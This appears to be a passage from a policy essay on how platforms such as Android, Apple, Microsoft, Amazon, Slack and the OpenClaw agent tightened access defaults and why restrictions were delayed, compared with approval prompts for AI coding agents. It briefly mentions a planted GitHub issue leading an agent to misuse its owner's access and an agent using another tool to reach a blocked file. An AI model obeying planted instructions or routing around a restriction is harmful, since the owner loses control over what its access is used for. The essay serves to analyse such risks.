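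Saltzer and Kaashoek's advice to make the default safe relies on most users leaving it alone. Here, 62% of users had used bypass mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Whether people leave a default alone may depend on how often they notice it. Approval prompts interrupt people all day and come with a button to turn them off, whereas GitHub's read-only default for automated jobs goes unnoticed until a job needs to write something. People are probably more likely to keep a strict default that rarely bothers them.

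The default still had some effect, as even the most experienced users approved some actions manually in more than half of their sessions. Anthropic also suggests that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. In the records, someone who wanted no prompts from the first day but only found the setting in the third week would look the same as someone who had come to trust the agent more or depend on it for their work.

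While auto mode is on, it suspends the broadest allow-rules users have set, including those that let any Python program run, because commands allowed by these rules would otherwise skip the classifier. It doesn't change the settings files, so users can restore the rules by switching modes.

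## Case histories from mobile phones

Several times since 2013, Google and Apple have taken permissions away from phone apps that people were already using. None of the studies of coding agents did this with an agent. The phone cases are an imperfect guide to agents because it was usually the app's developer who lost access, rather than the phone's owner. But the dates are well documented, and outsiders measured some of the effects.

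### App Ops

Until 2013, anyone who installed an Android app had to accept every permission it requested or do without the app. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called this all-or-nothing choice the fundamental problem with Android's permissions (EFF, 2013). Developers relied on this arrangement. Users could revoke a permission only by uninstalling the app, so developers could write code that assumed the app would always have it.

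Android 4.3, released in July 2013, had a hidden screen called App Ops that let people switch off individual permissions for apps they had installed. Anyone who added a small launcher app could open the screen and, for example, stop the song-identification app Shazam from tracking their location.

In August, a Google engineer, Dianne Hackborn, disabled the App Ops screen in Android's source code. CommonsWare's *App Ops Activity Out of AOSP* (2013), a post on a site for Android programmers, called this promising for developers, because undocumented switches could easily have caused widespread crashes. The 4.4.2 update removed App Ops from phones in December. Google told EFF that it had released the feature by accident, and that the feature was experimental and could break some apps. John F's *Google clears up App Ops confusion* (2013) quoted Hackborn at length, saying that the screen was a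 tool for engineers and had never been meant for users.

EFF was suspicious and argued that the breakage was easy to fix. Older apps could receive a fake location, an empty address book or an all-zero device number, while newer apps could get a clearly defined error. Users who wanted to keep App Ops had to refuse an update that also fixed security bugs.

Neither Google nor EFF said how many apps broke. The worry about breakage was probably sincere, since CommonsWare had raised it four months before Google did. But if Hackborn was right, Google would have removed an unfinished engineering tool anyway, so the episode is weak evidence that dependence defeated a control.

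### Run-time permissions and the target version

Google announced a proper replacement in May 2015 and released it that October in Android 6. Apps began asking for sensitive permissions during use, and users could refuse or later change their minds. The prompts cover only permissions Android classes as "dangerous", such as access to contacts or location. Android still grants "normal" permissions at installation, according to *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026). Network access is one of these, although EFF had asked in 2013 for a way to switch it off.

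Applied to every app at once, the change might have broken any that assumed they had all their permissions. Google avoided this by using the target version, a number with which developers declare which version of Android they built an app for. Android 6 corresponds to number 23. When someone installs an app, the phone reads its target and chooses between the old rules and the new ones:

| | Phone with Android 5.1 or older | Phone with Android 6 or newer |
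|---|---|---|
| App targets 22 or lower | Grants everything at installation | Grants everything at installation, but the user can withdraw permissions later |
| App targets 23 or higher | Grants everything at installation | Asks during use, and the user can refuse or withdraw |

The top right cell shows the loophole. A developer who left the target at 22 could keep publishing new features and bug fixes, and the app would still receive all its permissions at installation, even on the newest phone. *Runtime Permission Issues in Android Apps* (2021) describes how the user could withdraw a permission in the settings, but MentorMate, a software consultancy, noted that Android then warned that this might break the app. Mutchler, Safaei and colleagues warned in *Target Fragmentation in Android Apps* (2016) that apps with outdated targets ran in a compatibility mode that disabled other important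 security changes too.

Google did offer developers reasons to switch to runtime permissions. In *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*, a Google notice, Lake (2015) said that new users would no longer face a list of permissions before installing an app, and that updates adding a permission would no longer have to wait for the user's approval. The second benefit mattered at a time when many apps were adding permissions. In *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store*, Taylor and Martinovic (2016) reported that about 25,000 apps were requesting additional permissions every three months.

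### How many apps delayed, and why

About 18 months after Android 6 came out, most popular apps still used the old permissions. Taylor, Beresford and Martinovic (2017), in *Intra-Library Collusion*, examined about 15,000 apps with over a million downloads each and found that roughly 60% still targeted API level 22 or lower. Of these, 64% had been updated since the release. So the developers of about 38% of all the apps examined were still working on them but had kept the old permissions, and another 22% of the apps had not been updated.

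Taylor and colleagues concluded that many developers had little incentive to switch. That is plausible, but a developer with no wish to collect extra data may also publish a quick bug fix and put off rewriting the code that handles permissions.

In *Delaying Informed Consent* (2019), Mayya and Viswanathan tried to separate these motives. They installed 13,599 popular apps on simulated phones and updated them every month from April 2016 to March 2018, recording each app's target and permissions. They grouped apps by purpose and treated a permission as essential if more than 75% of the apps in a group requested it. By this test, location is essential to a navigation app but the call log isn't.

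Apps that requested more non-essential permissions were more likely to delay adopting the new version, while the number of essential permissions made no significant difference. Mayya and Viswanathan found that the same apps had not been slow to adopt Android 5, which didn't restrict permissions in this way. This makes it less likely that their developers were slow to adopt new versions in general.

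Viswanathan told Maryland Today, in *App Developers' Bad Behavior Doesn't Pay*, that the pair had expected "operational issues" to explain the delays and were surprised to find signs of strategy. Their data also show some neglect, since apps that had gone longer without an update were less likely to move. The 75% test also wrongly counts a permission as non-essential if an app needs it for a feature that its rivals lack.

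After apps moved, they requested about 6% fewer non-essential sensitive permissions than similar apps that hadn't, but the same number of essential ones. The reduction was larger for apps that moved late. Mayya and Viswanathan suggest that users had learned to refuse such requests by then, though late movers may also have had more of these permissions to drop. Users' ratings rose by only about 0.004 of a star after the move.

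The final version of *Delaying Informed Consent*, which covers 13,691 apps, reports that delay significantly reduced an app's downloads and ratings, and that apps with advertising were among those more likely to delay. Some developers may have decided that the data was worth the lost downloads, or may not have connected the lost downloads to the delay.

This kind of dependence differs from workflow dependence. A torch app that sells its users' contact lists would work just as well without access to contacts. The developer's income depends on the permission, but users lose nothing by refusing it.

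### Google Play closes the loophole

Google closed the loophole through its app store. Greenaway (2018), in *Updating your games for modern Android*, wrote that new apps had to target Android 8 (API level 26) or higher from August 2018, and updates to existing apps had to do so from November. After that, a developer who wanted to fix a bug in an old app had to accept run-time permissions too.

More than 150,000 apps added support for run-time permissions during 2018, according to Cunningham (2019), of Google's Android security team. Cunningham didn't say how many would have done so without the deadline. Google Play had over 1.6 million apps in 2016, which means many others must have added support earlier, had no sensitive permissions to request, or remained without support.

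The rule didn't affect apps that received no updates. In April 2022, *Expanding Play's Target Level API Requirements to Strengthen User Security* (Vitaldevara, 2022) announced that from November the store would also hide apps that targeted very old versions of Android from new users on newer phones. Developers could request a six-month extension, and people who had already installed such an app could keep using it and even reinstall it. This grandfathered existing users, so nobody lost an app they relied on.

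Cunningham reported that over 95% of the spyware Google detected outside Google Play deliberately targeted version 22 or lower to avoid the prompts. Google began warning people who tried to install apps with old targets, and several large Chinese app stores adopted their own target requirements. In 2023, eight years after Android 6, Android 14 began refusing to install any app with a target below 23, but it didn't remove those already on a phone.

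Even then, the prompts didn't entirely stop apps from accumulating permissions. Android asks users to approve groups of related permissions, so once a user approves one, an app update can add another from the same group without a new prompt.

### Call logs and text messages

Google moved much faster on call logs and text messages, two of the most sensitive kinds of data. Any Android app could request access to them. Backup, caller-identification and automation apps relied on this access. An automation app might, for example, send a text when the phone's owner left work. Many other apps read incoming messages only to find the code that confirmed a new user's phone number.

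*Providing a safe and secure experience for our users* (Bankhead, 2018) announced in October 2018 that only the app a user had chosen for making calls could read the call log, and only the chosen messaging app could read texts. Google would start enforcing this after 90 days, in early January 2019. The notice also described substitutes, such as a tool that let an app get a confirmation code from a text without access to the whole inbox.

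After developers whose apps had no adequate substitute for the access complained, Google added exceptions for uses such as backup, caller identification and task automation. It let developers who applied for an exception continue until March 2019. They had to explain on a form why their app needed the access, which put the burden of justification on them, consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

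In early 2020, Google reported that the number of apps accessing this data had fallen by 98%, and that the remaining 2% needed it for their main purpose. Google was assessing its own policy, and the figure counts apps rather than users. It also doesn't show how many apps lost a feature that someone valued. Still, if close to 98% of the apps could give up the access or replace it within about a year, most of them had never needed such broad access.

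### File storage and forgotten apps

Restricting access to files took much longer. An app with Android's storage permission could read every file in the phone's shared storage, including photos, downloads and documents that other apps had saved there. File managers and backup apps needed this access, and many other apps found files by their location on the phone.

Google introduced "scoped storage" in test versions of Android 10 in March 2019. An app could freely open its own files but would have to go through the system for most others. Developers protested that they needed more time, and within weeks Google let apps opt out by adding one line to their configuration. Google said the next year's Android would apply the limits to all apps, whichever version of Android they targeted.

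Android 11, released in 2020, enforced limits on access to shared storage only for apps that targeted Android 11. Google Play made that target compulsory for new apps in August 2021 and for updates that November. Even then, a developer could keep the old access for people who updated from an earlier version of the app, until they uninstalled it. File managers and similar apps could apply for a special permission to reach all files.

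Of the Android cases, this one best fits the claim that dependence delays controls. Hyrum's law would predict the trouble, because many apps had come to rely on the layout of a shared space that developers had never been told to avoid. Google eventually imposed the restriction, about two and a half years after announcing it.

Android 11 also began automatically removing an app's sensitive permissions if the user hadn't opened the app for a few months. At first this applied only to apps that targeted Android 11. In December 2021, Google began extending it to phones running Android 6 or later, and users could switch it on for apps that targeted older versions of Android.

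Few people depend on an app they haven't opened for months, so users had little reason to object to the change. The main exceptions are apps that work in the background, such as those that let parents see where their children are. Developers of these apps can ask users to turn the feature off.

Mistakes are also easy to correct on a phone. When someone reopens a forgotten app, it asks for the permission it needs and they can grant it immediately, whereas an agent working overnight has nobody there to ask.

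### App Tracking Transparency

Apple gives each iPhone an advertising identifier, a number that apps can use to recognise the phone. If a game and a shopping app send the same number to an advertising company, the company can link what one person does in both. Before 2021, apps could read the number unless the user had found and changed the setting that blocked access. Advertisers used the number to choose who saw an advertisement and to check whether the advertisement led to a sale, and many free apps relied on advertising income.

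In June 2020, Apple announced App Tracking Transparency, a requirement that every app ask its users before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Facebook warned that the change would hurt its business. In September, Apple postponed the requirement until 2021 to give developers more time. In December, Facebook ran full-page newspaper advertisements arguing that small businesses would suffer. The requirement took effect in April 2021 with the iPhone update iOS 14.5.

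Unlike Android 6, the update did not exempt apps built for older versions. An app without permission received an identifier of all zeros, much like what EFF had suggested for Android's device numbers in 2013. The app could keep running but could not use the number to recognise anyone. Apple had also imposed a set of privacy prompts on all apps at once in 2012. Mayya and Viswanathan attribute Google's gentler approach to the fragmentation of Android across many makers' devices.

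Most people refused to be tracked. A year after the launch, the analytics company Flurry put the share who agreed at about a quarter, and AppsFlyer, another analytics company, put it at a little under half. The figures differ partly because the companies counted different groups of users. Tracking had previously been the default, so requiring users to answer a prompt changed the outcome for a large share of them.

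The financial effect is harder to measure. Meta, Facebook's parent company, told investors in February 2022 that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion that year, or roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. Meta had campaigned against the change and had reason to blame Apple for a bad year. Its revenue fell by 1% in 2022, then grew by 16% in 2023 with the prompt still in place. The loss may have been real, but it was too brief or too small to keep Meta from growing again.

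In 2022, Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared versions of 1,759 apps from before and after the new rules. Apple's system did prevent apps from collecting the identifier without permission, but the average number of tracking libraries, the pieces of code that send data to advertising and analytics companies, stayed about the same. Many apps still collected details such as the phone's model and language, which can be combined into a "fingerprint" that identifies the phone. The researchers found some apps creating such fingerprints through a shared server, in breach of Apple's rules.

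Apple had therefore closed one route to the data but left another partly open. An agent that can't use one tool may likewise reach the same file with another, so anyone who judges a restriction by counting refused requests could overestimate how well it works.

### The competition rulings

The strongest challenge to App Tracking Transparency came from competition authorities, who objected to how Apple treated rivals. The French authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and the Italian authority fined it €98.6 million that December. Both found that Apple had placed an excessive burden on other companies, which often had to ask users for consent twice, once through Apple's prompt and once to comply with European privacy law.

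Germany's Bundeskartellamt opened a case in June 2022 because Apple's rules apparently didn't apply to its own use of data. In February 2025, it took the preliminary view that Apple might be favouring its own services in this way. Apple then proposed changes, and the authority asked publishers, media groups and data-protection authorities to comment on them. According to AppleInsider's *App Tracking Transparency under the gun by German antitrust investigators*, Apple's own system for measuring advertisements would stay the same because Apple maintains that it doesn't track people across apps.

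The German authority made Apple's commitments binding in a decision dated 13 August 2026. Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reported the central finding that Apple's own apps had more favourable consent prompts than other developers' apps. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) listed the main changes. The prompt will lose its warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", and publishers will get up to 4,000 characters to explain why advertising pays for their apps. Publishers will also have three approved ways to avoid asking the same person twice.

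Apple has four months from receiving the decision to make the changes, so they should appear around mid-December 2026. iClarified's *Apple Agrees to Rework App Tracking Transparency Prompts in Germany* (2026) reported that the commitments last seven years and apply to users in Germany. In October, Poland's competition authority also ordered Apple to change App Tracking Transparency. According to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026), the authority acted because other publishers faced extra consent steps that Apple's advertising did not.

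It is too early to know how much protection users will lose. German apps will still have to ask, but more people may agree when the prompt no longer warns them about tracking. In *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen* ("Apple must adapt its tracking protection"), Dachwitz (2026) expected longer and more complicated prompts. The German advertising association ZAW (2026) welcomed the finding as a basis for damages claims against Apple, which would add to the cost of the restriction.

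### What the lasting restrictions had in common

Apple and Google could enforce most of these restrictions because they controlled the main way to get apps onto phones. A developer who ignored the rules could lose the ability to publish updates or reach new customers. Both companies had also long since won their markets, so their timing fits Anderson's argument that platforms tighten security once they no longer need to court developers. Outside Google's store, where its control was weaker, spyware makers kept using the old target for years.

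A date mattered as well. Three years of encouragement had left many Android apps with the old permissions, and the 2018 deadline gave their developers a reason to change even if they preferred the old system. The time between announcing a restriction and enforcing it varied widely:

| Restriction | Announced | Enforced for app updates | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time permissions | May 2015 | November 2018 | 42 months |
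| Call logs and text messages | October 2018 | January 2019 | 3 months, or 5 with an extension |
| File storage | March 2019 | November 2021 | 32 months |
| App Tracking Transparency | June 2020 | April 2021 | 10 months |

The two slow restrictions were tied to the target version, which let developers put them off. The two quick ones applied regardless of an app's target version. They were also narrower, covering two kinds of data in one case and tracking in the other, so fewer apps had to be rewritten. Four cases are too few to tell how much of the difference in speed came from developers' ability to delay and how much from the amount of work required.

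The most effective restrictions also worked if the user did nothing. An unused app loses its permissions without anyone opening the settings, and iPhone apps can't read the advertising identifier until the owner agrees to share it. With App Ops, users had to find a hidden screen and choose what to switch off, and developers had no deadline for making their apps work without those permissions.

### How far the comparison extends to agents

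These few cases are well known partly because large companies fought over them in public. Restrictions that Google or Apple quietly dropped before release would be much harder to find, so the success rate among well-known cases is probably higher than the rate among all attempts.

The more serious difference is who loses out when access is restricted. App developers and phone owners often want different things, and a platform can side with the owners. When a company limits what its agent's token allows, the loss usually falls on the team the agent works for. That team may value what the agent did with the access, whereas few people miss a torch app's ability to read their contacts. Developers can also rewrite an app once for millions of users, but each team has to repair its own workflows.

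Agents also don't reach the systems they act on through a single app store. The nearest equivalent is a service that issues tokens, such as GitHub, because it can refuse an old token no matter which agent presents it. GitHub's classic tokens resemble Android apps that target an old version of the system. Google's deadline for those apps took effect three and a half years after it announced run-time permissions, but GitHub still supports classic tokens more than four years after introducing narrower ones.

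## Case histories from cloud, office and workplace software

A company that narrows its own agents' tokens is more like a seller of cloud or office software than a phone maker. When these sellers restrict access, they restrict their own paying customers, whose payroll runs and help desks may depend on the old access.

### Macros in Office files

A macro is a small program stored in a document. Accountants use macros to automate spreadsheets, but criminals also use them to install malicious software when somebody opens an emailed file. For years, Office showed a warning banner with an "Enable Content" button that let the macro run after one click, much like an agent's approval prompt.

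In February 2022, Microsoft (2022) told administrators that Office on Windows would start blocking macros in files from the internet. Windows attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to such files, and Office checks for it. The new banner has no button to enable the macro. Users who trust a file have to open its properties and tick "Unblock", which takes longer than clicking a button and is harder to do by reflex.

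The change reached preview users on 12 April. On 6 July, a user asked in a Microsoft forum whether the company had reversed it. According to No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros*, a Microsoft employee confirmed that it had and apologised that the rollback had started before the announcement. In a notice the next day, Microsoft cited feedback. On 20 July, Microsoft resumed the rollout, and a week later the block began reaching ordinary users.

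Microsoft didn't appear to have weakened the block in the meantime. Its notice described only clearer instructions, such as what to do about files on a shared network drive. ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* noted that there was still surprisingly little information about why any of this had happened. If the instructions were the main change, many of the complaints may have come from people who didn't know how to keep legitimate macros working.

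Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that a macro still runs if the file is in a trusted folder, if a trusted publisher has signed it, or if an administrator's policy allows it. Files whose macros a user had enabled before the change also stay trusted. This narrow form of grandfathering lets macros keep running in a workbook the finance team already uses, but not in a new spreadsheet from a stranger.

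Attackers reacted before most users had the block. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that the use of macro attachments in attack campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The announcements themselves, including one in October 2021 about an older type of Excel macro, probably caused much of this fall. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. A container such as a ZIP file carries the Mark of the Web, but the document inside may not. If it doesn't, Office treats the document as a local file.

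The decline continued after the rollout. IBM reported that spam carrying documents with malicious macros fell by 93% in 2023, with almost none after March. Attackers increasingly sent links or PDFs containing links, which companies can't simply block because so much ordinary email contains them.

These figures don't measure how many fewer computers criminals infected, and both companies sell defences against such attacks. Still, Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* described criminals trying one method after another without settling on a reliable replacement. The block seems to have at least made their work harder.

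### Password-only login in Exchange Online

Exchange Online is Microsoft's hosted email service for organisations. With "basic authentication", a program sends a username and password with every request, so it has to store the password, and a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, can't protect the account. The replacement, OAuth, gives the program a token that can expire and can be limited to certain kinds of access.

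In September 2019, Microsoft said it would turn off basic authentication for most ways of reading mail on 13 October 2020. When the pandemic began, it postponed this to the second half of 2021 for customers who still used basic authentication. In February 2021 it postponed again without giving a date, and that September it settled on 1 October 2022. Microsoft began turning it off then, but let customers turn it back on once, until the end of the year. The final cut-off came in January 2023, 27 months after the original deadline.

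Microsoft used the extra time to turn off basic authentication for new customers and for existing ones with no recorded use of it. By September 2022 it had done this for millions of organisations. It also ran rehearsals in which it disabled basic authentication for selected customers for 12 to 48 hours, then restored it. A two-day rehearsal will expose a program that logs in every day, but it has only about a 7% chance (2 days in 30) of catching one that logs in once a month.

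The 2022 switch-off didn't cover programs that send mail through a method called SMTP AUTH. Office scanners use it to email documents, and old business software uses it to send invoices and alerts. In April 2024, Microsoft announced in *Exchange Online to retire Basic Auth for Client Submission (SMTP AUTH)* (2024) that this exception would end too, with a deadline of September 2025.

Customers objected, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Delays Retirement of Basic Authentication for SMTP AUTH* (2026). In June 2025, Microsoft adopted a gentler plan to reject a small percentage of messages from 1 March 2026 and all of them by 30 April. Less than five weeks before the first rejections were due, it changed the plan again. Basic authentication for sending mail is now due to be off by default from December 2026, but administrators will be able to turn it back on. Microsoft will announce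 a final date in 2027. A related service for bulk messages has until 2028, according to Neowin's *Microsoft has an update on Exchange Online Basic Auth removal*.

The type of equipment may explain why the exception has lasted so long. A company can update an email program in an afternoon, but the maker of a ten-year-old scanner may never add support for OAuth. The owner then has to replace a working machine or send its mail by another route. Agents are easier to change in this respect because they are software and most get frequent updates.

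### Amazon's defaults for storage and server credentials

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. After many customers accidentally made private buckets public, Amazon introduced Block Public Access in 2018, a setting that overrides any rule that would open a bucket to everyone. Amazon turned it on by default for buckets that people created through its website, but not for those that programs created.

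In *Advanced Notice* (2022), published on 13 December, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said it would extend the default to all new buckets in April 2023. The rollout began on 5 April, and AWS (2023) reported on 28 April that it had reached every region, but AWS had also promised not to change any existing bucket.

Even this could break existing scripts, because AWS exempted only buckets that already existed. A script that had always created a new bucket and then made it public would now fail at the second step. Its owner could fix it by adding a command to turn off the block, and the failure would at least prompt someone to ask whether the files should be public.

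In 2024, Datadog found that about a fifth of the buckets it examined still lacked the block, although only around 1.5% were public. An old bucket without the newer protection is therefore usually still private, but one mistaken setting can expose it.

Amazon moved more slowly on the credentials that its virtual servers use. A program on a server can request them from an internal address, the Instance Metadata Service. In the original version, a plain web request to that address returned the credentials. An attacker could steal them by tricking a program on the server into making the request, much as the planted GitHub issue led an agent to use its owner's access. In 2019, an intruder used this kind of trick to take data on about 106 million people from the bank Capital One.

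That November, Amazon released a second version, IMDSv2, which requires the program to obtain a session token first. Most such tricks can't produce the request needed to get a token. But servers still accepted the old method unless their owners disabled it, and Amazon required the new one by default only on server types released from mid-2024. Datadog found that 7% of servers enforced IMDSv2 in 2022 and fewer than half did two years later.

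### Slack's all-purpose bot permission

Bots on Slack, a workplace messaging service, are probably the closest older parallel to AI agents. They read messages, post replies and handle files alongside employees, and dozens of teams in a company may come to use the same bot. Until 2020, a bot got its access through a single scope, "bot", that covered many permissions. Slack's *Understand app permissions* warns customers that apps requesting this scope are older and may have access to a wide range of actions and information.

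Elliott (2019), in *Introducing a dramatically upgraded Slack app toolkit*, announced narrower permissions and conceded that Slack's old bundle might allow more than customers wanted or developers needed. By then, customers were using more than 500,000 custom apps in a typical week. Slack's public marketplace listed about 1,800 apps, so marketplace rules could reach only a tiny share of the total, though listed apps often have many more users each.

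Slack released the narrow permissions in January 2020. *Moving to granular permission scopes*, a guide from the software integration company Workato, told customers that new apps would have to use them from February. But developers could still create "classic" apps with the umbrella scope until June 2024. The marketplace stopped accepting new classic apps in December 2020 and was due to start delisting old ones in November 2021, but Slack's *Discontinuing support for legacy custom bots and classic apps* (2024) gives May 2022 as the date of the requirement for listed apps.

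Under the same notice, all remaining classic apps would stop working in September 2025. Slack moved the date to March 2026, then to May, then to 16 November. In December 2025, Slack's *Classic apps deprecation paused* (2025) dropped the deadline, citing feedback from customers and developers. Slack still listed the retirement as "on hold" in 2026. The umbrella scope therefore still works almost seven years after Slack released its replacement.

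Slack's *Migrating classic apps* explains that Slack can't determine which narrow permissions an app needs, so the developer has to check every function the app calls. If the developer misses a permission, the app receives an error naming it, so the mistake is easy to fix. Workato did this work once for all its customers and gave them a list of 11 permissions for the bot and one for the user.

Developers who distribute their apps also need each customer to install the new version, because Slack can't convert existing tokens automatically. Doubrovkine, who had several bots with existing customers, found the migration quite challenging and chose to run old and new versions side by side. Workato described the migration as easy. Doubrovkine's bots, unlike Workato's, relied on a real-time interface that tokens with the narrow permissions can't use, which may explain the difference. Slack's guide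 advised developers to keep using a classic token if they needed that interface, for example because their app ran behind a company firewall. Slack has since offered another connection method, Socket Mode, that suits many of these developers.

Migration also doesn't guarantee narrower access. Slack's update tool starts with every permission from the old umbrella scope already ticked, and developers must untick those they don't want. A developer in a hurry can accept the list and keep nearly the same access, now split into smaller permissions. For some abilities, developers do have to make a fresh request. Slack notes that new bots need a separate permission to post in public channels they haven't joined, which classic bots could do from the start. Even after a customer installs the new version, the old token keeps working until somebody revokes it.

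Most developers probably objected to the deadline because it meant rewriting code and asking every customer to reinstall. The ticked boxes suggest they weren't defending broad access, since the new system let them keep most of it.

Slack did keep to its schedule for retiring an even older type of bot. It announced in September 2024 that "legacy custom bots" would stop working on 31 March 2025. Each of these bots served a single workspace, so one team could complete the migration by creating a replacement and swapping the token, unless the bot used the real-time interface. The classic apps that Slack left running include those whose developers can't complete the migration without their customers' help.

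An agent that many companies install through a shared connection would present the same difficulty as a distributed classic app, while one that a single company runs for itself is more like a custom bot, whose owner can replace the token without waiting for anyone else.

### Third-party access to Gmail

Google restricted outside apps' access to Gmail much faster. In July 2018, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that employees of some app companies had read users' emails. On 8 October, Google announced that only certain types of app, such as email programs, backup services and tools that help people work with their mail, could request access to consumer Gmail accounts. It also restricted apps' access to call logs and text messages on Android that day, as part of the same review.

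The Gmail policy took effect on 9 January 2019. Developers had until 15 February to apply for approval, and Google said that after 31 March it would revoke the existing access of those who hadn't applied. Apps that stored users' mail on their own servers, or sent it through them, also had to pass an outside security assessment, which Google expected to cost from $15,000 to $75,000 or more. A large company could afford that, but it might be more than a small developer's app earned in a year.

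Users lost features they relied on. IFTTT, a service that links other services with simple rules, removed all the rules that started when a message arrived in Gmail, along with one that created drafts. Someone who had set it to copy every emailed invoice into a spreadsheet had to find another way. IFTTT gave up its ability to read the inbox but kept the narrower ability to send mail from a user's account.

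Google judged apps partly by their purpose, which a list of scopes doesn't show. Permission to read mail might be reasonable for a backup service but not for a shopping app. Such a rule would be harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, which might both back up mail and shop.

### How late each restriction was

The table counts each delay from the first published deadline, up to 5 December 2026 where the restriction isn't yet in force.

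| Restriction | Announced | First deadline | Took effect | Delay | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office macros | February 2022 | From April 2022, in stages | July 2022 to January 2023 for the main applications | 3-week pause | Trusted folders, signed macros, files already trusted |
| Exchange login for reading mail | September 2019 | October 2020 | October 2022, final in January 2023 | 24 to 27 months | Sending mail |
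| Exchange login for sending mail | April 2024 | September 2025 | Not yet | 14 months so far | Administrators will be able to turn it back on |
| S3 public-access block | December 2022 | April 2023 | April 2023 | None | All existing buckets |
| Amazon server credentials | November 2019 | None | Mid-2024, for new server types | No deadline to miss | Existing servers and older types |
| Slack classic apps | September 2024 | September 2025 | Not yet | 14 months so far | All existing classic apps |
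| Gmail access | October 2018 | January 2019 | March 2019 | Under 3 months | Approved apps, business accounts |

A company with a short delay may still have acted slowly. Amazon extended its storage block to all new buckets on schedule, but more than four years after creating it. Slack first set a deadline for all classic apps in 2024, and its 14-month delay doesn't count the much longer period before that.

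The cases with the longest delays required many customers to change programs that already worked. Gmail's restriction also required this, but Google cut off access within six months of announcing it. One likely reason is that people who use Gmail at home don't pay for it, and the developers who lost access weren't Google's main customers. If Microsoft and Slack had moved as quickly, they would have broken the workflows of organisations that pay them every month.

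By that reasoning, a company that restricts its own agents should expect delays like Microsoft's. But it can ask each team what its agent does and help with the repairs, which Microsoft couldn't do for every owner of an old scanner.

### What grandfathering costs

Amazon met its storage deadline because it asked nobody to change an existing bucket. Grandfathering avoids most breakage and complaints, and it stops the problem from growing. But it leaves the oldest access in place, and that access is often the riskiest because it was granted under looser rules, the employee who understood it may have left, and the account or bucket has had more time to accumulate sensitive data.

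How long the risk lasts depends on how quickly old resources disappear. If they last L years on average and have the same chance of being replaced in any year, the share remaining after t years is

e^(−t/L)

Suppose a company's servers last one year on average and its storage buckets last ten. Three years after a new default takes effect, about 5% of the old servers and 74% of the old buckets remain. Grandfathering might be sensible for the servers, but for the buckets it would mean accepting the old risk for a decade or more.

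Turnover can also make progress look better than it is. The share of Amazon servers that enforce IMDSv2 could have risen substantially without anyone tightening an old server, because companies deleted old servers and started new ones with safer settings. Similarly, a company could report a higher percentage of narrow tokens by issuing many new narrow tokens, even if it left every old token unchanged.

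An exemption for existing apps also gives developers a reason to keep them. Since June 2024, nobody has been able to create a classic Slack app, so a developer who deletes one can't get it back. A developer might keep one running just in case, even if hardly anyone uses it. An agent's owner might likewise keep its old administrator token if they knew that the replacement would have fewer permissions.

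Microsoft's handling of Exchange suggests a better rule would exempt only access that people are using, instead of all old access. Most software identities in Microsoft's cloud data were inactive, so this could put most old accounts out of an attacker's reach. Rare jobs like the annual tax filing would still need a quick way to restore access. Slack took a similar approach to its over-permissive "test tokens" in 2020. It stopped issuing them and let existing ones continue, but warned that it would periodically revoke unused ones.

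The Office rule about trusted files limits the exemption in another way, by covering only particular files that a user had already approved. An accountant who had enabled one old workbook didn't gain the right to run every future macro. An employer could likewise let an agent keep write access to the three repositories it already changes and deny it write access to the other 47. GitHub's change to its workflow tokens left a broader exemption, since new repositories in an old organisation could inherit the old default.

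Grandfathering is probably more dangerous for agents than for buckets. The old settings on a bucket that has stored the same reports since 2018 still cover only those reports. An agent can keep the same token while its vendor replaces the model and its users give it different work, so the exemption comes to cover actions that nobody considered when granting access.

### Quiet successes and abandoned attempts

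As with the phone cases, the best-known examples aren't a representative sample. They leave out plans that companies dropped in private and restrictions that arrived on time and broke little. Companies announce such restrictions briefly and no one argues about them, which is nearly what happened with Amazon's change to new buckets.

Slack's public list of retirements gives a fairer view of one company. The version with entries up to May 2026 lists 21 changes as retired and only two as on hold. Most of the 21 got little attention outside Slack, and many were small, such as the end of a sign-in link or an old desktop installer. Few involved permissions, so security restrictions could be put on hold more often. Some completed changes also ran late. Slack planned to retire an old file upload method in March 2025 but didn't do so until that November.

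Classic apps are one of the two retirements on hold. The other is an interface for saved messages and reminders, which Slack had already replaced with another feature. Slack announced in July 2023 that it would remove the interface, which would not have tightened anyone's access. Evidently, companies can struggle to remove something that other programs call even when the removal has nothing to do with security.

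## Case histories from AI agents

Slack took more than a year to pause the retirement of its classic apps. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, introduced a restriction in March 2026 and withdrew most of it within a week.

OpenClaw runs on its user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. Its help forum, which had about 130,000 members that month, described it as "The AI that actually does things". To carry out requests, it needs tools that read and change files and run commands. OpenClaw sorts these tools into profiles. The "messaging" profile lets the agent handle only messages and past sessions, "coding" adds file access and commands, and "full" is unrestricted.

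### A default that lasted five days

OpenClaw version 2026.3.2, released around 3 March, made the messaging profile the default for new local installations. OpenClaw (2026) listed this as a "breaking" change, meaning one that may disrupt existing set-ups, and explained that new users would have to turn on the broader tools themselves. This is a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. Users could restore the old behaviour by changing one word in a settings file.

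Complaints followed immediately. CoClaw's *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026), an article on a third-party site about the software, gathered reactions from the first four days. Users called the agent "dumb now" or said it was "just chatting". One person reported on GitHub that their agent could no longer run commands or touch files, only chat. Another asked for a file in the agent's own workspace and learned that the tool for reading files was unavailable.

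CoClaw didn't count the complaints, and it openly discusses in its article how well the story would do in search results. The article is better evidence of what annoyed people than of how many were annoyed.

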